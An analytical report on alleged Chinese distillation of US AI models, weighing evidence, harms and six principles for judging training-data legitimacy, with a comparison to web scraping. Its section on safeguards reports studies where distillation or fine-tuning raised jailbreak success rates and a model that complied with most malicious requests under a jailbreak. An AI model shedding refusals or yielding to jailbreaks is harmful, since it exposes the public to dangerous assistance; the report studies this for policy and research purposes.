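The argument includes four possible harms from distillation. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons, and a student model may learn its teacher's abilities without its refusals. A Chinese company's model may then reach the army or the police. Distillation may also weaken US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, because a laboratory that collects answers from a US model needs less computing power. Finally, the US company may never earn back what it spent if a rival sells similar abilities for less.

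All four depend on how much the student gains. If distillation adds little to a model that is already close to the best, the Chinese army would have had much the same model anyway, and the US company would face much the same competitor. Most of the public evidence consists of counts of the answers that Chinese companies collected, which do not show how much the student gained.

### The accusations

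Most of the figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

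| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with tools, coding, data analysis, image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Multi-step reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

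In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, combined the two disclosures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The total was at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, but SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the counts. They could be too low, since they cover only the activity that one provider noticed. They could also include ordinary use. Uren notes that the resellers who supply Claude in China also serve students, professors and software developers.

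The US government's accusations are broader and less exact. Kratsios made his charge about Moonshot and Claude Fable 5 in July. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory naming six companies, the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies also accused Moonshot of distilling 18 US models, including Fable 5, and called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

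"Billions of tokens" could mean two billion or several hundred billion, and the difference greatly affects what a student model could learn. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government ordered them. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded, weeks before planned talks between the two presidents.

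The best evidence from the Chinese side is a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

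The review shows that distillation is common in Chinese industry and that researchers there publish papers about it. It provides less evidence about harm, because the quantities in these papers are tiny compared with Anthropic's figures and academics elsewhere also openly distil commercial models.

### How much distillation adds

The direct way to measure the gain from distillation would be to train a model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. The Center for a New American Security explains that outsiders can't do this for a leading Chinese model because they have neither the company's starting model nor its data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the gain from indirect evidence.

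In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published shortly after Anthropic's February announcement, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens an exchange. For comparison, the example answers used to train Ai2's Olmo 3 came to 20 billion tokens. Lambert therefore thinks the two companies may have collected enough to improve their post-training meaningfully, but he expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect.

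That last judgement may be a little too quick. On Lambert's own assumption, DeepSeek collected between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, puts the amount needed to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model at around 4 billion, so DeepSeek's total is close to an amount known to work. But the smaller models in that experiment started far behind R1, while DeepSeek already had one of the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek also used Claude partly as a grader, which yields marks rather than worked solutions. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled GPT, Gemini and Grok models too, so Anthropic's figure probably doesn't cover everything it collected.

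Epoch AI's essay also uses public experiments to show what distillation can do. DeepSeek trained several sizes of Qwen2.5 on R1's answers. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
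| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but under half on the other two tests, so the choice of test can greatly change how effective distillation looks. Epoch AI's essay combines several such results, which weakly suggest that distillation lets a company reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power. That is a large help, but it would close only part of a gap like the one in 2025, when Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined.

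Developers who train models tend to give lower estimates of how much distillation helps, because of how the strongest models now learn to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model has to make these attempts itself. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that a rival's answers mostly give this process a starting point, and that most of the improvement comes afterwards. The paper also notes that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any example reasoning, which worked, though less efficiently. However, DeepSeek's web data contained answers from OpenAI's models, so this was not a completely clean test.

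Lambert reads the public research the same way and thinks distillation is becoming less important as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that teams building fully open models have struggled to benefit from newer teachers. He disagrees with the government about the July accusation because Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3. He thinks a rival's answers could still help a company get started in a field where it has little experience, such as research-level physics.

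The Center for a New American Security reasonably replies that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market put a lot of effort into these campaigns, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't worthwhile. MiniMax's behaviour supports this, since it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. But distillation can be worthwhile without adding much ability. The developer at Zyphra, which also distils, says that companies prefer it because paying human experts to write solutions is slow and expensive. US companies spend billions on such experts. Chinese companies could hire their own, although the Center thinks China's industry for this is underdeveloped. If they can, losing access to Claude would make their work slower and more expensive, but perhaps have little other effect.

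The history of the gap between US and Chinese models also supports the accusers less than it first appears to. SCSP's chart, which combines more than 50 tests into one score, puts the best Chinese model about 26 points behind the best US one in September 2023, about 3 behind in January 2025 and about 9 behind in November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns they describe from late 2024 onwards, so most of the narrowing came before those campaigns, and the gap widened as they grew. It might have widened further without them, and earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed. SCSP cautions that a narrowing gap doesn't show what caused the narrowing.

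A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, also crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner testified that distillation provides at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the primary factor. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, call its influence "plausibly significant" and list it alongside smuggled chips, espionage and the use of US models for research. I think distillation most likely made a real but secondary contribution, which was larger for the companies that collected the most and for the skills they had barely begun to train.

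### Whether safeguards survive

Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. Researchers have tested this on small models, and mostly found a loss.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make small models safer by training them on the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini 3.1 per cent of the time. The rate for one student, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent after distillation, and repeated runs averaged almost 20 per cent. The rate for Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters went from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent, which could easily be chance, although that model gave fewer safe answers and more unusable ones.

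In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), all three student models became easier to attack on most tests. The largest increase was 35 percentage points, again for a Gemma model. The damage was smaller when the researchers trained without the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. This suggests that the format of the training data caused some of the damage, regardless of who wrote the answers.

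The experiments compare each student with the same model before the training, so they show that further training can weaken safeguards the student already had. Training that doesn't involve distillation can do this too. In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi found that further training on harmless data could weaken a chatbot's refusals. A company that distils its own model, or an open-weight one with permission, runs the same risk.

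A developer that wants to pass on safeguards can partly do so. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a method in which a small model trained for safety corrects a Llama student token by token. The best results came from splitting the training between safety and general ability. Training for safety alone reduced the student's general ability and also made it easier to attack. The method needs more access to the teacher than customers get when they buy Claude's text, so a developer distilling Claude couldn't copy it directly. That developer could still do its own safety training afterwards, as any developer has to.

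Nobody has published a comparison of a leading Chinese model trained with and without Claude's answers. The nearest evidence is a test that CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, ran in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the US models tested. That is a serious weakness, but it may be there because DeepSeek put less work into safety. A company that wrote all its own training data and neglected safety would produce an equally dangerous model.

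Distillation could still make a poorly guarded model more capable. Alibaba allegedly collected answers on software engineering, which requires many of the same skills as finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Uren, Anthropic told lawmakers that the campaign would help Chinese companies match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview sooner. How much sooner depends on the unmeasured gain from distillation.

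### Military users and chips

There is good evidence that the Chinese state uses models from the accused companies. Just Security cites dozens of army procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek, and the Center for a New American Security cites a unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. SCSP found documented state use of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. DeepSeek, the company most often linked to the army, has by far the smallest count of exchanges with Claude. Alibaba is a stronger example for the accusers because it has both a large count and documented state use.

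In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Sunny Cheung (2026) of the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers for direct links between distillation and military or surveillance work. Cheung found that researchers from an army unit had distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code. Another group, at a university with roots in weapons manufacturing, had distilled Claude to build a classifier that could monitor social media. In most of the surveillance research, the models being distilled were Chinese. Cheung wants action against such distillation but says that its role in Chinese AI is "not decisive".

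These papers show military use of US models' answers, but the uses are modest, and an army that wants code summaries could get them from an open-weight model. Cheung warns that publication lags the work by a year or two and that the papers probably show only part of what is happening. That warning is reasonable, but it is a reason to look for more evidence, and anyone who bases a policy on it should say that the evidence is still missing.

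The argument about chips is easier to support. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74 per cent and China's at 14. A Chinese company that buys answers from Claude is using someone else's chips, so Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". If Epoch AI's rough estimate is right, distillation is worth several times a company's own computing power at some stages of training.

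A company that distills another's model still has to run its own reinforcement learning, which takes a great deal of computing. Anthropic uses this to defend export controls, saying that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. Distillation is only one of several things that weaken the controls. Just Security describes smuggled chips and Chinese companies renting computers abroad, and notes that in January 2026 the US government relaxed its rules on selling some advanced chips to Chinese buyers. The effect of distillation on the controls should be compared with the effects of these.

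### The return on investment

Training a leading model costs much more than copying part of its ability, so a distiller can charge lower prices. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) analyses a two-company market in which a newcomer distils the established company's model, the best available. The newcomer saves on data, and under some conditions its lower prices win it the whole market. Investors who fear this could put less into the next model.

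The result shows what could happen under the model's assumptions, but real markets differ in ways that help the established company. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that imitation works badly on long tasks. A student model trained on finished examples makes a small mistake, reaches a situation the examples never covered, and makes a larger one. Customers increasingly want models to do long tasks, such as a day of programming. The established company also has some months to profit before rivals catch up, as Thompson argued. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. A three-month lead is valuable for a product that earns most of its money while it is new, but it is not very long.

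Anthropic told lawmakers that these campaigns turn "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment into a subsidy for competitors. That figure is what US companies spent on AI in general, whereas the harm would be the sales they lost because of distillation. Nobody has published a figure for those lost sales, and they would be hard to separate from sales lost because Chinese companies charge less for other reasons. The US agencies make a better point about DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost, which they say leaves out the cost of the distilled data, according to The Next Web. If so, investors who took the figure as proof that a leading model is cheap to build from scratch were misled.

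Defences against distillation can also do harm. Toner warns that they would probably flag legitimate customers. The agencies suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers, with no way of knowing.

### What scraping costs websites

Crawlers strain servers and raise bandwidth bills, which hurts small or non-profit sites most. Other sites have made complaints like iFixit's, which reported a million visits in a day. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, reported that one AI crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024, much of it the same files repeatedly because of a fault. The bandwidth cost the site more than $5,000. The Wikimedia Foundation, which depends on donations, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and videos had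 risen by 50 per cent since January 2024. Automated programs accounted for about 35 per cent of its page views but 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic, because they open obscure pages that its servers don't keep ready.

The bills that crawlers cause for websites are small by an AI company's standards and easy to prevent. A crawler that works slowly and doesn't download the same page twice does little harm.

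Losing readers does more harm to sites that depend on advertising or subscriptions. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits. Wikipedia reported in October 2025 that its human page views had fallen by roughly 8 per cent in a year, and attributed the decline partly to AI answers and partly to young people's preference for social media video.

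Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, compared how often AI companies' crawlers fetched a page with how often the companies' products sent a visitor back. In June 2025 the ratio was about 14 to 1 for Google, 1,700 to 1 for OpenAI and 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic. The last two are probably too high, since visits from the companies' phone apps often carry no record of where they came from, but even a large correction would leave the exchange very one-sided.

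Training does not cause all of this harm. A search engine can fetch a newspaper article and summarise it using a model that never trained on that newspaper, so a rule against training on the newspaper's archive would not bring those readers back. The evidence from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, bears more directly on training, because people turned to a chatbot that had learned programming partly from such sites. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to those sites.

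Unlike the research on Chinese distillation, that study makes a comparison with places where the event it studied didn't happen. But it measures the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, not the effect of training it on Stack Overflow. A chatbot trained without Stack Overflow would still have learned a good deal of programming from manuals and public code, and might have drawn away many of the same people.

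Competing output raises the same difficulty. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, a website where people hire freelancers. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in the occupations most exposed to it, such as proofreading and copy-editing, got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. These losses date from 2023, when models were much weaker than today's. Some of these freelancers' work is presumably in the training data, but so is the work of millions of people who lost nothing. The two San Francisco judges disagreed about whether the law should count this kind of competition, known as market dilution, as a harm.

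A company that scrapes and a company that distils can offer the same excuse, that the model would have been nearly as good without this source. For a single blog, the excuse is almost certainly true. The best Chinese models may well have been nearly as good without Claude's answers, too. But the excuse is false for human writing as a whole, because no language model would exist without it. Nobody has claimed that a model depends on distillation to that degree.

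### Size, reversibility and who pays

Distillation could cause the worst harms. A distilled model with weak safeguards could help someone release a disease or shut down a power grid, and people could die. That would be far worse than the slow servers and lost clicks that scraping causes. But it hasn't happened, and nobody knows how likely distillation is to be the deciding factor in such an attack. Scraping has already done harm, and researchers have measured several of its effects, although nobody has added them up.

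Distillation and scraping each do some damage that is easy to repair and some that is hard or impossible to undo. Blocking a crawler ends the load on a server, and a US company whose rival has caught up can regain its lead with its next model. But nobody can recall a published open-weight model, so lost safeguards are much more serious in Kimi K3 than they would be in a model that Moonshot kept on its own servers. A forum whose experts have left is hard to rebuild, even if every AI company respects its wishes from now on. A developer also can't simply remove one writer's work from a finished model.

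Those harmed by distillation and scraping differ most in what they can do about their losses. Anthropic can block distillers and write to Congress, and its investors chose a risky business with large potential rewards. A freelance copy-editor or a volunteer who maintains a software manual has no such means and was never offered a share of the rewards. If legitimacy depends on consequences, a dollar lost by the copy-editor should probably count for more than one lost by Anthropic.

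Both practices also have benefits. Distillation gives people cheap models that they can run and modify themselves, and scraping made useful chatbots possible. A government that counts only the harms of distillation and only the benefits of scraping will confirm the distinction it already wanted to draw.

A distilled model can endanger the public whether or not its maker had permission to distil it. A company that distils an open-weight model under a permissive licence, removes its refusals and publishes the result hasn't wronged the provider, but its model may be as dangerous as one built on stolen access. Anyone who fears hostile actors using models without safeguards has reason to restrict the release of such models, including American ones, whatever data they were trained on.

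## Six candidate principles tested on nine cases

Prevention of harm is one of six principles that people use to judge how a developer got its training data. Many arguments mix several of them, although they give different answers. One sentence is enough to state each:

1. **Free learning.** A developer may train on any text that it can read.
2. **Consent.** A developer may train on a text only if the person or company behind it has agreed to that use.
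3. **Honest access.** A developer may train on any text that it obtained without lying about who it is and without getting round a block.
4. **No substitution.** A developer may not, without permission, train on a source's work to build a product that replaces that work in its own market.
5. **Reciprocity.** Whoever trains on others' work without asking may not forbid others to train on its own.
6. **Prevention of harm.** A developer may not train on data if doing so is likely to cause serious harm that would not otherwise happen.

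The honest access principle, as used here, prohibits only lying to gain access and bypassing blocks. Most people who hold the access view also condemn breaking terms of service, but that needs a separate test because it determines how case 7 compares with case 2.

The verdicts in the table are this report's own analysis. They assume that the developer is building a general-purpose chatbot and that the rival is a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which trained its own model partly on scraped text. "Unclear" means the principle gives no answer, or the answer depends on a disputed fact or a further choice.

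| Case | Free learning | Consent | Honest access | No substitution | Reciprocity | Prevention of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrestricted public page | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2. Page that refuses crawlers | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 3. Pirated book | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
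| 4. Licensed archive | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 5. Own model's outputs | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Unclear |
| 6. Licensed outputs | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Unclear |
| 7. Rival's outputs, bought openly | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Unclear |
| 8. Rival's outputs, false accounts | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear |
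| 9. Rival's outputs, posted by users | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### The unclear verdicts

The consent principle does not clearly settle cases 5 and 6 because it is unclear how far back the agreement has to go. Anthropic can agree to train a small Claude on a large Claude's answers, but the novelists whose books trained the large one have not agreed. If their agreement is necessary, this routine industry practice is illegitimate.

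Case 6 can involve another missing agreement. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, published by the investment firm Sequoia, describes Western laboratories using Chinese open-weight models to train their own. It cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. If Anthropic's accusations are right, a developer that has Alibaba's permission to train on Qwen's answers may be acquiring abilities that Alibaba took from Claude without permission. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises developers to check the licence of the model that generates their data as carefully as the licence of the human text it replaces. The advice is sensible, but the check goes back only one step, so a permissively licensed Qwen model passes it.

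The no-substitution principle depends on how broadly one defines a replacement. Under a narrow definition, the new product has to do the same job as the source. Ross's search engine, for example, did the same job as Westlaw. A broad definition also counts generated books that dilute the market. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, calls the US Copyright Office's application of the broad definition to fair use untested and unconstitutional. The narrow definition would permit most training on novels, but it would still forbid some scraping, since a chatbot that answers programmers' questions does the same job as Stack Overflow.

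Under reciprocity, companies that trained models without asking lose the right to refuse, but the principle doesn't establish that right for anyone else. It therefore doesn't settle whether a blogger who has never trained a model may keep crawlers out. It also leaves case 8 open, because a company that can't forbid training may still object to lies.

Prevention of harm gives a verdict only on the licensed archive. In the other cases, the verdict depends on whether the model has safeguards and on how much the data adds to the model, which nobody has measured for a leading model. Even with better evidence, the principle would not distinguish case 7 from case 8, because the developer gets the same answers in both.

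### A page that refuses and a provider that refuses

In case 2, a developer scrapes a blog that disallows AI crawlers in its robots.txt file, using a crawler that identifies itself truthfully. In case 7, a developer buys Claude's answers under its own name and trains a competing chatbot on them, which the contract forbids. In both cases the source has refused and the developer is open about its identity. The free learning and honest access principles permit both acquisitions, and the consent principle forbids both, so anyone who wants to permit one and forbid the other has to name a difference between them.

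The most obvious difference is that the customer has an account and accepted its terms, while the scraper did not, so only the customer breaks a promise. But if the blogger adds a button that says "I agree not to train on this page", and the developer's program clicks it, the scraper has broken a promise too. And if Anthropic lets anyone question Claude on an open page, with no account and only a notice asking competitors not to train on the answers, the distiller has promised nothing. The verdict changes in both cases, although the text, the refusal and the use stay the same.

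This reasoning therefore shows that the customer in case 7 wronged its supplier by breaking a promise, but not that Anthropic has a claim to the answers themselves or a complaint against someone who gets them without an account.

Anthropic tells site owners that its crawlers obey robots.txt and will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, so it doesn't treat a promise as the only thing that matters. If Anthropic obeys because a clear refusal deserves respect, then a refusal can count even without an account, and a developer that ignores the refusal in case 2 does wrong. If it obeys out of courtesy or caution, it could reasonably stop obeying, and the blogger has no principle to rely on.

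*Large Language Models and Scraping*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, calls large AI companies' scraping unethical. Its example is a hypothetical student's crawler that ignores robots.txt and never pauses between requests, so it mixes ignoring a refusal with overloading a server. A slower crawler that ignored robots.txt would test the refusal alone, and consent is the only one of the six principles that clearly forbids such a crawler.

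Another possible difference is that Anthropic sells Claude's answers, while a blogger writes for readers and the post's value as training data is a by-product. Taking what someone sells may seem worse than using what they have left in the open, but this test counts against scraping a newspaper at least as much as against distilling Claude. A newspaper also sells its articles, and publishers now sell the right to train on them. Anthropic doesn't sell competitors that right, so the answers' value as training data is closer to a by-product. The customer in case 7 has also paid the asking price for the answers.

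AI companies mostly justify their restrictions by appealing to competition. Anthropic explains its rule by saying it expects customers not to use its services to "undermine our product offerings". Toner told the Senate that academics commonly distil the major companies' models, and that people largely accept this if the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor. Some models, such as Ai2's Olmo, are hard to classify on this test. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the Olmo models are distilled from a mix of open and closed models. Ai2 is a non-profit, but a business can download Olmo and use it instead of paying for Claude.

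The competition test separates Claude from a family's travel diary, which chatbots don't compete with, but it groups newspapers and programming forums with Claude. A company that uses the test to condemn case 7 can't use it to excuse scraping those sites.

The account and the competition make a stronger argument together than either does alone. A developer that promised not to build a competitor and then built one has done something worse than scraping the travel diary. But suppose a newspaper puts its articles behind free accounts, on condition that nobody uses them to train a news chatbot. A developer that signs up and trains one anyway has behaved just like the customer in case 7, so an AI company that wants its own clause respected on these grounds has to respect the newspaper's too.

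### Why false accounts do not settle the open purchase

Almost nobody defends case 8. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter whose supporters include Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and IBM, opposes sweeping restrictions on techniques that matter to AI innovation, but it accepts that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise "legitimate concerns". Even a strict defender of free learning can condemn the lie as a wrong separate from the training.

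The principles that forbid case 8 do so for different reasons. Consent forbids it because the provider refused, honest access because the developer lied, and no substitution because the new chatbot will compete with the provider's. Someone who condemns the false accounts could hold any of these principles. Case 7 separates honest access from the other two because it keeps the refusal and the competition but removes the lie.

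It also helps to consider a case with the lie but without the refusal. DeepSeek allows customers to distil its models. Suppose that a US company does so through false accounts, perhaps to keep the purchase out of the news. The consent and no-substitution principles permit the training, but the company has still deceived its supplier. It would have committed the same wrong if it had used DeepSeek's answers for something other than training.

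Accusations against distillers often fail to distinguish these cases. The hallmarks of a "distillation attack" that Anthropic lists, such as massive volume and highly repetitive prompts, describe distillation in general rather than fraud, and would also fit a customer that distils Claude under its real name.

Wording matters in legislation too. A law against using a false identity to get a model's answers would cover case 8 and leave case 7 to the contract, while a law against "unauthorized distillation" would cover both. Anthropic's evidence of fraudulent accounts supports the narrower law, but does little to show whether open purchases need a law.

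### Answers that customers posted

The honest access principle permits case 9 because the developer has not lied to anyone or bypassed any barriers. The consent principle forbids it because nobody connected with the page has agreed to training.

Under the milder, opt-out form of consent, the verdict depends on whose silence counts as agreement. If only the blogger's agreement matters, case 9 is the same as case 1 and the developer may go ahead. If Anthropic's agreement matters, the developer has to respect a refusal that isn't on the page, for text that isn't labeled as chatbot-written. The only sure way to obey would be to stop scraping pages written since chatbots became popular. A rule that a careful developer can't follow is a poor basis for blame, so requiring only the blogger's agreement is more workable.

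Willems predicts that training and distillation will be indistinguishable once machines write most of the text online. Applying the consent principle would then require either reliable labels on machine-written text or a decision that providers lose their say over an answer once a customer publishes it.

Honest access has a problem here too, because someone else can do the collecting. Consider three people who publish Claude's answers:

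- A blogger posts Claude's explanation of the pen question because it helped with a child's homework.
- A researcher publishes 100,000 answers for other people to study, a case that Willems also raises.
- A friend of the developer buys a million answers and puts them on an open website for the developer's crawler to find.

If the friend used a real name, honest access permits the developer to train on all of these. Anyone who thinks promises matter would call the friend's website a trick, because the developer avoided breaking a promise by having the friend break it. Anthropic's rules also forbid helping a third party to train a competing model, so they cover the friend. They would not normally cover the blogger, and whether they cover the researcher would depend on whom the collection was for. The Vicuna team, which trained on ShareGPT, was in between, because it went looking for ChatGPT's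 answers but hadn't arranged for anyone to post them.

A narrow repair would be to add that a developer may not arrange for someone else to do what it may not do itself. This rule covers the friend and a laboratory that hires a reseller with false accounts. It still permits case 3, because the developer didn't ask anyone to stock the shadow library.

A broader repair would forbid a developer from knowingly using what someone else obtained dishonestly. That would probably cover many pirated books, since the people who upload them often bypass a paywall or copy protection. But it would also cover case 6. A US company that believes Anthropic's accusations and trains on the answers of an accused company's open-weight model would be knowingly using what the accused company gained through false accounts. Someone who holds the access view therefore has to excuse the use of pirated books, condemn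 some American use of Chinese open models, or rely on copyright to treat books differently.

### The argument from reciprocity

Nick Vincent and Jason Willems both accuse AI companies of claiming a freedom to train that they deny to others. The companies defend scraping by saying that a model turns text into statistical patterns, rarely repeats it word for word, learns much as a person does, and doesn't depend on any single document. Willems argues that distillers can offer similar defences, because a student model has its own parameters, rarely repeats the teacher's answers exactly, learns like a pupil from a tutor, and doesn't depend on any single answer. Willems concludes that the harder a company argues for fair use, the more it weakens its case against distillers.

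Two of the comparisons are weaker. Willems says that scraping doesn't replace the original article and that distillation doesn't copy the teacher's parameters or design. But a student model can take customers from the teacher without copying either. Willems also describes distillation as using an official interface without breaching security, which fits case 7 but not case 8. The comparison therefore fails under the no-substitution and honest-access principles, and a company that relies on either one can rebut it.

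As with Vincent's carpool comparison, only a demand for consistency remains, and a company could also meet it by restricting both practices. *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*, by the US privacy group EPIC, uses the charge of inconsistency to argue for consent. It criticizes companies like OpenAI for gathering data without the agreement of the people the data is about, who may not be the people who wrote it.

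Reciprocity goes further than consistency, because a company that scrapes loses its right to refuse when others take from it. The best argument for it is that the web is a shared resource. Some free software works on similar terms. Anyone may build on the code, but those who distribute an improved version must let others build on that version. Ben Thompson's proposal in Stratechery to protect scraping and distillation in the same law is close to this bargain. However, the software's developers chose their terms, whereas a legislature would have to impose the bargain on the people who wrote the web.

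One objection to reciprocity is that if Anthropic wronged novelists by training on their books, a laboratory that distils Claude does nothing to repair that wrong. The novelists are still not paid, and another company now profits from abilities that their books helped to create. A defender can reply that reciprocity only determines whether Anthropic may forbid the distillation, so the novelists can still complain about both companies. That reply is sound, but it limits reciprocity to disputes between AI companies. The principle would do nothing for writers unless it encouraged companies to ask their permission.

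The rule might make licensing more valuable, because a provider that trained only on text whose owners had agreed would keep its right to forbid distillation. The rule would need a threshold, though, because a developer training on trillions of words could easily include an unlicensed page by accident.

The other objection, made by Anthropic and Just Security, is that distillation can spread dangerous abilities without the safeguards. A laboratory in Beijing with an unguarded model is a bigger worry than another chatbot trained on the New York Times. Even if Anthropic has lost the right to complain, the public still has an interest in safe models, which is a good reason not to let reciprocity override every other rule.

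But the objection relies on prevention of harm, and anyone who accepts that principle must also apply it to cases 5 and 6, where the developer has permission. Concern for safety therefore supports rules on testing and releasing models, whoever supplied the data, much more than it supports a clause that only stops competitors.

### Combinations and their costs

People can combine these principles without contradiction if they say which one gives way. The combinations below are also original analysis.

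| Combination | Cases forbidden | Main cost to its holder |
|---|---|---|
| Free learning, limited by honest access | 8 | Writers can't refuse crawlers, and AI companies can't object to open distillation |
| Honest access, plus keeping promises | 7 and 8 | AI companies must obey every contract they accept, and can't object to case 9 |
| Consent from every source | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, and perhaps 5 and 6 | AI companies lose most of their training data, and writers must respect Anthropic's refusal |
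| Consent for human work, honest access for model outputs | 1, 2, 3 and 8, and the customers' own words in 9 | Writers must explain why the work of Anthropic's staff gets less protection |
| No substitution, plus honest access | 7 and 8, and scraping of sites that a chatbot replaces | AI companies must license news sites and programming forums |
| Consent and honest access, with refusals lost through reciprocity | 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, and 7 if the rival asked for its own data | Writers get nothing when one AI company distils another |

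Lambert and the supporters of the Nvidia letter could adopt free learning, limited by honest access. OpenAI and Anthropic could most easily defend honest access plus keeping promises, since they already require customers to accept their terms. They would then have to stop calling an open purchase free-riding, and to respect any ban on training in terms they had accepted.

Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. The founder is Zhang Yiming. ByteDance is not among the companies that Anthropic or the US agencies have accused. But YouTube creators are suing it over videos that it allegedly scraped by getting round technical protections. If they are right, ByteDance broke the rule of honest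 access when it collected the videos, even though it followed a strict rule on distilling rivals' models.

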